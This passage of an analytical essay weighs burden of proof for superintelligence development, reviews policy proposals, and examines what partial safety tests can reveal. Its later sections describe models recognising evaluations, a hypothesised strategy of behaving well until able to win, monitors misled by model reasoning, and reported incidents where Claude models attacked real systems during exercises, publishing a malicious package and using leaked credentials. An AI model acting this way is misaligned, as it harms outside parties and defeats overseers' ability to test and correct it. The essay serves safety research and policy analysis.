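The cookie comparison is also weaker than it looks. People trust the colleague partly because they know a lot about colleagues, including how rarely they poison anyone when they could get away with it, but nobody has such figures for AIs. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line reply to the three critics, adds that leading models probably know when people are testing them, and that an AI that doesn't believe it can escape or take over may not try.

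A more basic reply is that a claim can be hard to test and still be true. Nobody can yet test whether a superintelligence would resist shutdown, but that alone cannot make the claim that it would less probable. The denial is equally untestable, and the two probabilities add up to 1, so they can't both fall.

People have reason to be suspicious of high confidence in a claim that can't be tested, because those who hold it have had no test results to correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI's mature preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however developers train it. This claim needs much more support than the claim that misalignment is a serious possibility.

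Defenders of such confidence sometimes point out that the end of a process can be easier to predict than its course. A spectator can be sure that a strong chess program will beat an amateur without being able to predict a single move. But the spectator's confidence comes from thousands of games such programs have already won. And an astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can usually also predict where it will appear in the sky next month. A theory of superintelligence need not predict every step on the way, but it should predict something its rivals do not.

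### Whether the optimists' claim is equally untested

Defenders can raise the same objection against optimists, who claim that the methods that keep today's models safe will continue to work, or that developers will improve them in time. The decisive test of that claim is also to run a superintelligence, which nobody has done. After months of reading and conversation, Nielsen (2023) found in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* that strong evidence is intrinsically difficult to present on either side, so people rely on their prior beliefs, their interests and their friends.

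The symmetry holds for the decisive case, but less clearly for the evidence so far, because optimists can point to the good behaviour of existing models. How much this helps them depends on what the pessimists predicted. Suppose optimists gave the mostly good behaviour seen so far a probability of 90 percent in advance. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

| What the pessimist predicted | Probability of the good behaviour so far | Factor in favour of the optimist |
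| --- | --- | --- |
| Capable models will misbehave openly | 10% | 9 |
| No particular prediction | 50% | 1.8 |
| Models will behave well until they could win | 90% | 1 |

The data are strong evidence against pessimists who expected AIs to misbehave openly. They are evidence neither for nor against pessimists who expected AIs to behave well until they could take over. Those who switch to the second view after seeing the data are still not entitled to disregard that evidence, and to that extent the complaint about explanations after the fact is fair.

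The prediction of good behaviour followed by betrayal dates back at least to a 2014 book by Bostrom, and it also appears in Yudkowsky's 2022 list, written before the release of ChatGPT. A critic can still fairly object that the prediction makes a long run of good behaviour uninformative. It therefore needs other support, such as experiments in which models behave differently when they believe nobody is watching.

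So the symmetry is only partial. Optimists have a large body of data about systems that could not have taken over, but they must also assume that the results will transfer, which no amount of data from such systems can fully test. Pessimists have a general argument and some worrying experiments, but they must assume that the results will not transfer well enough. The data should probably move an undecided person somewhat towards the optimists, but not so far that they consider the question settled.

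Even if the evidence for and against a claim were equally strong, wrongly accepting it and wrongly rejecting it would not be equally bad. Philosophers call the harm from such mistakes inductive risk, and it affects who should have to supply the missing evidence.

### Who accepts the claims on theory alone

It is hard to find anyone who openly says that people may accept claims about superintelligence as established because no safe test exists. Dawid would not say this even about string theory. Ruthenis may come closest, because if current models provide almost no data, theory is nearly all that remains. But Ruthenis's essay argues that the reassuring evidence is irrelevant, which is different from saying that the theory needs no evidence.

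In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky denies that he wants people to rely on pure theory, but he is discussing how people could make a superintelligence safe. His denial leaves open how confident anyone should be, before any decisive test, that an unsafe one would kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares are extremely confident on that question, and most of their confidence rests on theory. They do not say that evidence is unnecessary, and they offer some, which their critics consider weak. The disagreement is therefore about how much their arguments and observations should raise a person's confidence in the claim. I think these arguments and observations fall well short of establishing the claim. But their proposal, an international ban on building superintelligence until someone has solved alignment, needs much less support. Someone who gave their prediction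 only a 5 percent probability and used the worked example's loss of 100 would also refuse to launch.

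## Who must prove what before the test is run

Neither Yudkowsky and Soares nor their critics can run the decisive test to convince the other side, so people need a rule for what to do while the question stays open. A burden of proof is such a rule because it determines which side must produce evidence and what happens if neither does. One reason to place the burden on whoever risks the worse mistake comes from an old dispute in the philosophy of science.

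### Inductive risk

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient should demand more evidence than someone checking a batch of belt buckles. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded for the claim that their bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked the question.

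Carl Hempel introduced the term "inductive risk" for this problem in the 1960s.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. A batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to animals, and the scientist who tests it cannot choose one standard of evidence that suits both. Jeffrey argued that the scientist should instead report the probability that the vaccine contains no live virus and let each user decide. Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 95 percent has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95 percent. Jeffrey answered that a person can have a degree of belief without accepting any statement about it.

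Heather Douglas revived Rudner's side in 2000 by looking at the choices scientists make before they have a probability to report. In studies of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, pathologists had to decide whether borderline slides of rat liver showed tumours. Different groups examined the same slides and reached different counts. Counting more of the doubtful slides as tumours raises more false alarms but misses fewer real tumours. Any probability calculated from the counts depends on that choice. An AI evaluator faces the same problem if a model deletes a log file during a test and nobody can tell whether it was concealing something or doing routine cleanup.

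Douglas later added the restriction that values may influence how much evidence a person requires but may not replace evidence. A tobacco company's possible losses, for example, are no reason to think that smoking is safe.

Even if Jeffrey was right about the scientist's job, someone has to act on the reported probability, and the standard for acting depends on the stakes. In the earlier example, a system passes a partial test and the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.6 percent. Developers who put the loss from disaster at $L$ times the gain from a safe release would accept a risk of up to $1/(1+L)$. If $L$ is 100, that limit is about 1 percent and they would go ahead. If $L$ is 1,000, it is about 0.1 percent and they would hold back, even though the test result and the estimated risk are the same.

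The stakes also determine how much evidence is enough. If the chance of danger starts at 10 percent, a loss of 100 requires evidence that lowers the odds of danger by a factor of about 11. A loss of 1,000 requires a factor of about 111, and a loss of a million requires a factor of about 111,000.

### What the burden shift says

Applied to superintelligence, the argument implies that anyone who wants to run a test that could end in irrecoverable disaster must first show that it is safe enough. Critics do not first have to prove that disaster would follow.

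The rule is incomplete unless it also specifies how safe is safe enough, who judges the evidence, and what happens when the evidence is missing. American drug law shows why the last of these matters as much as the others. Under a 1938 law, a manufacturer had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but the application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the government stopped it. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly found it incomplete, and each time this restarted the 60 days. The drug was still not on sale in the United States when doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects. A 1962 law required the agency to approve a drug before it could be sold, so a drug could no longer reach the market because a reviewer was slow or overworked.

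Shifting the burden of proof does not require everyone to presume disaster until someone disproves it, although some people move from the first claim to the second, much stronger one. The two differ as an acquittal differs from a belief in innocence. A juror who thinks a defendant is 80 percent likely to be guilty should vote to acquit, because the prosecution has not met its standard, but may reasonably decline to hire the defendant.

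Presuming disaster would also distort other decisions. If a government learns of a rival's superintelligence project and presumes that it will kill everyone, almost any means of stopping it will look justified, including an attack that might start a nuclear war. If the government instead believes that the risk is 5 percent, it has to weigh that risk against the risk of war. An attack is also dangerous and irreversible, so by the same reasoning a government that wants to launch one bears a burden of proof.

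The burden shift resembles the precautionary principle from environmental policy, which has several versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration holds that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This allows governments to act under uncertainty but doesn't specify what anyone must prove. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists issued in 1998, goes further and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. The rule for superintelligence is narrower than Wingspread's because it covers only tests that might leave nobody able to correct a mistake.

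### Would the same reasoning forbid everything?

Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, so if every act required proof of safety, people could do nothing. Ord and colleagues considered this objection to their argument that a safety report may contain a hidden flaw. They replied that no plausible mechanism links dropping the pencil to the end of the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two expected losses cancel.

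Critics of a technology must therefore show a mechanism that makes disaster more likely if people act than if they refrain. For superintelligence, the proposed mechanism is a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend and can stop them from correcting it. People dispute how likely this is, but the pencil example has no comparable mechanism.

Ord and colleagues also faced the complaint that a possible flaw in a safety argument could just as well mean that the risk is lower than the report claims. In general it could. But if a report gives a risk of one in a billion, there is hardly any room below that figure and a great deal above it. They even applied their reasoning to their own paper. In their example, allowing for flaws raises a reported risk of one in a billion to one in a million. A reader who thinks their method 90 percent likely to be wrong should still arrive at about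 one in ten million:

$$0.9 \times 10^{-9} + 0.1 \times 10^{-6} \approx 10^{-7}.$$

In a stronger version of the objection, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strict precaution can forbid inaction as well as action, because both carry risks. A superintelligence might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war that would otherwise kill everyone, so refusing to build one is also risky. The pencil reply no longer works, because there is now a mechanism for harm on both sides, and people have to compare the sizes of the risks. Suppose, generously, that a safe superintelligence would remove every other threat of extinction, and that those threats amount to 0.1 percent a year (an invented figure). A year's delay then adds about 0.1 percentage points of risk. The delay is worth it if a year of safety research lowers the risk of the launch by more than that.

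### Delay costs lives

Delay also puts lives at risk. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die every year, or roughly 0.8 percent of everyone alive. If a safe superintelligence could have saved all of them, a year's delay has to lower the chance of killing everyone by about 0.8 percentage points to offset those deaths, counting only people alive now. Anyone who dismisses these deaths is ignoring half of the inductive risk. But the required reduction is modest if the risk is anywhere near 10 percent and researchers are making progress.

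The harm caused by delay is a stronger reason to choose a sensible standard and review evidence quickly than to put the burden of proof on critics. American drug regulators faced complaints about delay in the 1980s, when people with AIDS were dying while promising treatments were still in trials. The government responded with faster routes to approval, but manufacturers still had to supply the evidence.

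The most serious difficulty with shifting the burden of proof is that a drug company can meet it by running a trial on a few thousand volunteers, while developers of a superintelligence might have no equivalent. If the evidence the rule requires is impossible to get, the rule amounts to a permanent ban. Its supporters should say in advance what evidence would satisfy them. It could be something like the Los Alamos calculation, which combined tested theory with deliberately pessimistic assumptions, or a record of successful predictions about weaker systems. A supporter who cannot describe any sufficient evidence holds an unfalsifiable position, like the theorist the critics object to.

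### A rival may run the test anyway

Holding back a system gains less if someone else will release one anyway. In the worked example, releasing a system with a 10 percent chance of being dangerous was worth −9.1, and holding it back was worth 0. Suppose that if the developers hold back, a rival will release an equally dangerous system with probability $q$, and that everyone shares the gain or loss whoever releases it. Holding back is then worth $-9.1q$, which is still better than releasing unless the rival is certain to go ahead, in which case the two are equal.

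A developer therefore needs to be *safer* than the rival for the argument to work. If the rival's system has a 20 percent chance of danger, its release is worth

$$0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 100 = -19.2.$$

Releasing first is then the better gamble if there is more than about a 47 percent chance that the rival would otherwise release its system. This assumes that the first release prevents the rival's. If the rival releases its system anyway, people face both risks.

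Each developer can justify releasing its system by arguing that a less careful rival is likely to release one anyway. If two companies each think themselves more careful, both will release, and at least one of them is wrong. A developer who relies on this argument should have to support its two premises, that the rival is likely to go ahead and that its own system is safer. The existence of rivals therefore changes what the developer has to show, but the burden of proof stays with the developer. Rivalry is also the best argument for applying the rule to all developers at once, which between countries would require an agreement that does not exist.

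### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

The limit $1/(1+L)$ falls towards zero as the loss $L$ grows. If someone counts every person who might ever live and sets $L$ at a trillion, developers would have to show a risk below one in a trillion, which no real safety argument could do. The same person would have to take seriously even a far-fetched story in which failing to build a superintelligence leads to the loss of a trillion lives. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who has no weapon but promises an astronomical reward in exchange for a wallet.

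Developers can be asked to carry the burden of proof even if the stakes are not astronomical. If disaster were only 10 times as bad as a safe release is good, release would be worthwhile only if the risk of disaster were below about 9 percent, and many AI researchers put the risk near or above that. Only people who consider the danger extremely remote would need astronomical stakes to justify a burden, and they have good reason to distrust a calculation that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous harm. Regulators usually avoid this problem by setting a fixed limit on the risk, as they do for damage to reactor cores. A fixed limit is somewhat arbitrary, but a developer can at least try to meet it.

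### The case for resilience

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for assigning a probability to AI catastrophe. An insurer can price car insurance using data on past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules of the game. We have neither a useful set of past cases nor a precise model for AI catastrophe, so estimates of its probability are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude.

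"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. It gives the asteroid YR4 as a comparison. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements effectively ruled out an impact. But astronomers could measure the asteroid's path without going near it, and people disagree about whether uncertainty about superintelligence can be reduced as safely.

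Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary caution to catch most failures. If a robot told to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible" ignored traffic laws, people would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem, and note that defenders can examine a model's internals and use other AIs to help. They therefore side with those who expect lessons from weak systems to carry over to stronger ones.

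Another, political argument against restrictions is that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and the belief that superintelligence would be uncontrollable is controversial. This argument has force against licensing all AI research but is less convincing against restricting the dangerous test itself. A company that runs the test exposes billions of people to a risk on the basis of its belief that the system is safe, and reasonable people can reject that belief too.

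Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover, instead of trying to keep powerful AI in few hands, which they call nonproliferation. They sort resilience policies into four groups. The first protects democratic institutions such as a free press, the second builds expertise and transparency, and the third develops early warnings and defences against known risks. They think these three would help whatever AI turns out to be. The fourth includes open release of models and competition among regulators. They acknowledge that this group could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they would pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course.

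They think nonproliferation is hard to enforce because the necessary knowledge is widespread and training costs keep falling, and that a single leak or a cheaper training method could defeat it. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that nuclear treaties could at least control enriched uranium, whereas AI has no comparable bottleneck and rivals can match the best models within months. They also note that the American government once restricted encryption software as a tool for criminals but later gave up, and encryption went on to make online banking possible.

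According to the essay, a government needs an especially strong justification when it restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Kapoor and Narayanan have misuse in mind, where a terrorist or hacker does the damage and the AI company only made the tool. But if a superintelligence escaped control, the company that built and ran it would be directly responsible. By their criteria, then, a rule limited to the dangerous test needs less justification than a rule against releasing useful tools, though it would still apply before anyone had demonstrated the harm.

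By November 2026 the position's emphasis had shifted slightly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, and announce an organization that will measure progress towards it. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available. They favour many kinds of defence, of which alignment is only one, and write that resilience, "the most neglected component today, must become central."

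Resilience is good policy against failures that people survive, and it may make some otherwise fatal failures survivable. It cannot replace a burden of proof for the remaining failures, because nobody would be left to recover from them. The two policies usually don't conflict. A government could fund better cybersecurity and pandemic defences now and still require evidence before anyone runs a system that might defeat them. They do conflict over open release, because a single mistaken decision to release a model cannot be reversed.

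### How real proposals place the burden

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, comes closest to fully shifting the burden of proof. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The ban would stay in place if the evidence never arrived. The statement does not specify who would measure the consensus or what evidence should produce it. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but it has no legal force.

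A safety case, or structured argument for safety, puts the same burden on the developer. In September 2025, Google DeepMind's safety framework included a review of such a case before the external launch of models that reach certain dangerous capabilities. But companies that write safety cases under their own policies also choose the standard and judge whether they have met it, so the burden is weak.

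The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, describes the choice but doesn't take a side. The first edition, of January 2025, says that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, their measures may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may come too fast for them to respond. The report mentions two ways to ease the dilemma: preparing measures that take effect when particular evidence of risk appears, and requiring developers to provide evidence of safety before release. Only the second shifts the burden of proof to developers, since the first leaves it with whoever has to detect the danger.

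Two papers from 2025 address where the evidence should come from. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by demanding more proof of harm. AI companies control much of the access that researchers would need to find such proof. The paper therefore argues that regulation should first aim to bring evidence to light, and lists 15 measures for doing so. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues are more sympathetic to waiting for evidence before imposing strong rules, but they also want governments to help produce it faster, for instance by encouraging tests before release and protecting outside researchers from legal threats.

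Lawyers distinguish a duty to produce evidence from a duty to persuade. The measures in both papers mostly require developers to produce evidence, so someone else still has to be persuaded that a system is dangerous before anyone can stop it. Requiring evidence may be enough for harms that build up gradually, but it helps with a critical try only if the evidence that companies disclose is relevant to the dangerous case.

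The main bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, combines several of these approaches. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), it covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and places heavier duties on larger developers. They would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the very largest would have to hire licensed outside verifiers. A summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, says the verifiers would judge whether a developer's framework is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk. The largest developers would therefore have to show that their procedures are adequate, but not that a particular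 model is safe.

The government would need to find a danger before it could stop a model. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit models that pose an imminent risk of catastrophe, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, would make stopping a model harder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the government could block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on a similar scale from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Outside evaluators would report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The companies could pay these evaluators, as long as the payment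 did not depend on the result.

To block the model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case (Hashim 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of *failing* to block the model. In Rudner's terms, the court is told to weigh the consequences of only one of the two possible mistakes. A judge would presumably consider the danger anyway, since the government's whole case would be about it, but the omission matters when the evidence is close.

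Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. There is also a fair argument for involving a court, since a government that can halt a product on its own authority may use that power against companies it dislikes, and a judge offers some protection against this.

| Proposal | Who must show what | If nobody shows it |
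| --- | --- | --- |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Supporters of building it: scientific consensus on safety, and public support | Nobody builds it |
| Company safety case | Developer: the system is safe enough, by the company's own standard | The company holds back, if it keeps to its policy |
| Evidence-seeking measures | Developer: disclose what it knows | Release goes ahead |
| FRONTIER Act | Largest developers: adequate procedures. Government: imminent catastrophic risk | Penalties for poor procedures, but no halt without imminent risk |
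| Anthropic's draft | Government: imminent catastrophic risk, to a court's satisfaction | Release goes ahead |

None of the legislation had passed by the autumn. In August, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and to add rules on containment, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill in early September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On 17 September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that no AI bill had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Anthropic's text was a draft for discussion, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety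 backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 20 October that the company would revise it.

Both American texts depend on the word "imminent". The FRONTIER Act, in the version from Rep. Trahan's office, defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Evaluators could probably show that a model which gives working instructions for a biological weapon meets that definition. They could also report a model caught trying to escape its developer's controls. The threshold is 50 casualties, so nobody would have to prove a threat to all of humanity. But a system that behaves well until it can win would give evaluators nothing to report, so the 72 hours would never begin. And if judges took "imminent" to mean that disaster was more likely than not, they would allow a system with a 40 percent chance of danger, which is 40 times the limit in the worked example.

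## What partial tests can show about a case they cannot reach

People can be sure of surviving a test only if it takes place before the system could defeat them, so the test's value depends on how many dangerous systems show signs of danger that early.

A partial test is informative if dangerous and safe systems respond to it differently and that difference still holds in the decisive case. The binary pulsar met the equivalent conditions in physics. Its orbit would not have shrunk as it did without gravitational waves, and the theory that fitted the orbit also held for merging black holes.

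The harmless test in the worked release example caught 95 percent of dangerous systems and wrongly failed 10 percent of safe ones. Suppose developers measured those figures on weak systems, and that only 60 percent of the systems that will later be dangerous already misbehave while they are weak. The other 40 percent look like safe systems and fail only as often as safe systems do. The test then catches

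$$0.6\times 0.95 + 0.4\times 0.10 = 0.61$$

of the systems that matter. A pass lowers a 10 percent chance of danger to about 4.6 percent, where the developers thought it would fall to 0.6 percent. The test works as well as ever on weak systems, but much of the danger has not appeared yet.

In an essay on controlling the motivations of AI systems, Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers train and test a model on safe inputs, where bad behaviour can't do irrecoverable harm, but they need it to behave well on dangerous ones. A result can fail to carry over because the model is hiding something, or because it changes in the new situation despite having hidden nothing. Carlsmith thinks the problem becomes much easier if researchers can rule out hiding. They can then study similar changes on safe inputs, with no adversary trying to mislead them.

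For example, researchers could train a model on tasks where it knows that people check its work, predict how it will behave where nobody checks, and then test the prediction. If they did this for many such changes in conditions, they would have a measured record of how well their predictions carry over. Carlsmith points out that safe inputs become scarcer as models improve. A system good enough at hacking may be dangerous to run on any ordinary computer, so most of the record would come from weaker systems.

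### What a clean record shows

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction $p$ of cases. The chance that it gets through $n$ independent cases without misbehaving is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

$$n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

when $p$ is small. After 3,000 clean trials, a tester can therefore rule out failure rates above about 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence, because a model with a higher rate would produce such a record less than one time in twenty. That still leaves room for a lot of failures. At a rate of 0.1 percent, a model that answers a million questions a day would fail a thousand times a day.

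The rule holds only if the trials are independent and the later cases come from the same conditions as the tested ones. Three thousand rewordings of one question are not independent, so they count as far fewer than 3,000 trials. Similarly, 3,000 summer trips without an accident are little evidence of how safely someone drives on ice, because the conditions are different.

Testers can do better than the 3/n rule if they measure more than pass or fail. Even when a small test produces no bad responses, some queries come closer to producing one than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce a particular bad response. They found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast failures at up to about a thousand times the tested volume.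 The failures included help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power. The method works for behaviour that is rare but already present under test conditions, and it gives no forecast for kinds of query that nobody sampled.

Finding examples of rare behaviour is also hard. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for making a model produce realistic examples of a chosen behaviour. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline, which samples responses until some show the behaviour and then trains a copy of the model on those. If a behaviour occurs once in a million responses, the baseline has to sample about a million to find each example.

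### A blind spot that every test shares

More tests help much less if the same dangerous systems pass all of them. Suppose 20 percent of dangerous systems pass every test of a certain kind, perhaps because they recognize such tests. Suppose also that each test independently catches 90 percent of the other dangerous systems, and that safe systems always pass. The table assumes a 10 percent chance, before any testing, that a system is dangerous.

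| Tests passed | Chance of danger without a blind spot | Chance of danger with a 20% blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 0.11% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.0001% | 2.2% |
| Any larger number | Closer and closer to zero | 2.2% |

A safe system passes all the tests with probability 1 and a dangerous one with probability at least 0.2, so a clean record can never favour safety by more than

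$$\frac{1}{0.2} = 5$$

to one. The odds of danger start at 1:9 and stop at 1:45, which is about 2.2 percent. The worked example allowed release only below about 1 percent, so the developers would have to hold the system back however many of these tests it passed.

The chance of danger falls below 1 percent only if no more than about 9 percent of dangerous systems pass every test. A second kind of test could achieve this by catching at least 55 percent of the systems that the first kind always misses. If the second kind always missed 20 percent of dangerous systems, independently of the first, only 4 percent would pass everything, and the chance of danger could fall to about 0.4 percent. If both kinds missed the same systems, the chance would stay at 2.2 percent. OPERA's run with short pulses had this limitation because it relied on the same faulty timing equipment as the original measurement.

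Researchers can't measure the size of the blind spot from test results, because it consists of the systems that no test has caught. They have to estimate it in other ways, such as by studying how well models distinguish tests from ordinary use.

### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and the rest from ordinary use, and asked which were which. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three closed-model families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google).

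Li and colleagues did not measure whether models act on this ability, but other researchers have found signs that some do. In studies that Li and colleagues review, changing the internal activity linked to awareness of being tested changed how models behaved on safety tests. The share of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent during its training. Because models can recognize a test without mentioning it, such counts are a lower bound on how often they recognize one.

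We cannot work out from a score of 0.89 alone how much dangerous behavior tests would miss. Suppose a dangerous model recognizes 80 percent of tests, misses the rest at random, and misbehaves whenever it mistakes a test for real use. It would pass 20 tests in a row only about 1 percent of the time, so patient testers would probably catch it. A more cautious model might misbehave only when it was almost certain that it was in real use. It could pass every test even if it was quite bad at telling tests from real use, though the same caution would often restrain it in real use too. So how a model acts when it is unsure matters at least as much as how often it guesses right.

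Li and colleagues also mention the opposite problem, in which a model behaves worse in a test because it has worked out that its actions there have no consequences. This can cause harm when a model mistakes a real situation for a test.

### The real internet mistaken for a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which a model has to break into a practice machine to find hidden information. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

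In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a package containing harmful code on PyPI, a public site that programmers use to download Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated.

Anthropic's researchers tested how far the evidence supported this. They showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79 percent of the pieces as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only 1 percent of its actions.

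The researchers then replayed the run from a point shortly before the model committed to its plan. When they added evidence that the system was real, the model wrote that it might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent. The share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 percent, so what the model wrote about its situation was a poor guide to what it would do. Only an unambiguous notice that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22 percent of replays.

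The other incidents had different causes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise authorized the attack. Adding a banner that forbade access reduced the share of replays in which it contacted the company's system from about 69 to 23 percent. An unnamed research model stopped attacking when it recognized a real company's name. When researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time, so the original run alone would have made it look safer than it was.

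These incidents show how much a failure rate depends on the conditions. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents of this severity, or about one in 120 million. When its researchers built a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. The two figures count different things, and the researchers designed the simulation to provoke bad behaviour. But researchers who saw a clean record on most of those transcripts would have had no warning of the rare combination of conditions that caused the incidents.

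Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. None of them included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and could not be solved within the rules. One of the company's monitors, an AI system that reads transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 percent.

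Two newer models did better in the simulated exercise. Claude Opus 5 took harmful actions in 31 percent of runs, and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 33 percent. Both took these actions only after writing that the environment was fake. Since it was fake, the simulation cannot show whether they would have stopped if the target had been real. Researchers could build a more convincing simulation, but they cannot safely repeat the incident.

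I think the incidents are evidence against expecting good test results to carry over by default, since a change as small as a working internet connection was enough to alter how the models behaved. They give less support to the theory that AIs are waiting for a chance to seize power, because Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, no attempt to conceal anything and no cooperation between models. In July the company described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, and it withdrew that description only after weeks of experiments. People could run those experiments because they had survived the failure and kept the transcripts.

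### Models built to misbehave

Researchers can also train a model to misbehave and check whether their tests detect the misbehavior. They call these models "model organisms", after the mice and flies that biologists study in place of humans.

Anthropic tested models in a simplified copy of an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which had involved OpenAI's models. None of Anthropic's eight ordinary models carried out the simulated attack. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8, which researchers had trained to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored, carried it out in 38 percent of runs. The test can therefore distinguish at least one kind of dangerous model from ordinary ones, which the results could not have shown if every model had passed.

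With enough such models, researchers could estimate how many dangerous systems a test misses. If it caught all 36 of 36, the reasoning behind the 3/n rule would put the miss rate below about 8 percent, which is roughly what the developers in the worked example needed. But this estimate would apply only if the 36 models resembled the dangerous systems developers might build by accident, and researchers can only build models with the kinds of misbehaviour they have thought of.

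Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, sees these models as one of the best ways to prepare for cases in which nobody can check a model's behaviour directly. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay from late 2025, Hubinger argues that researchers can practise on them because they know what is wrong with each one. Models that misbehaved without anyone intending it had been easy to catch up to then, because they stated their bad intentions in their reasoning and staged situations brought out the behaviour. Hubinger expects more capable models to hide their misbehaviour better.

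### Do repairs carry over to larger models?

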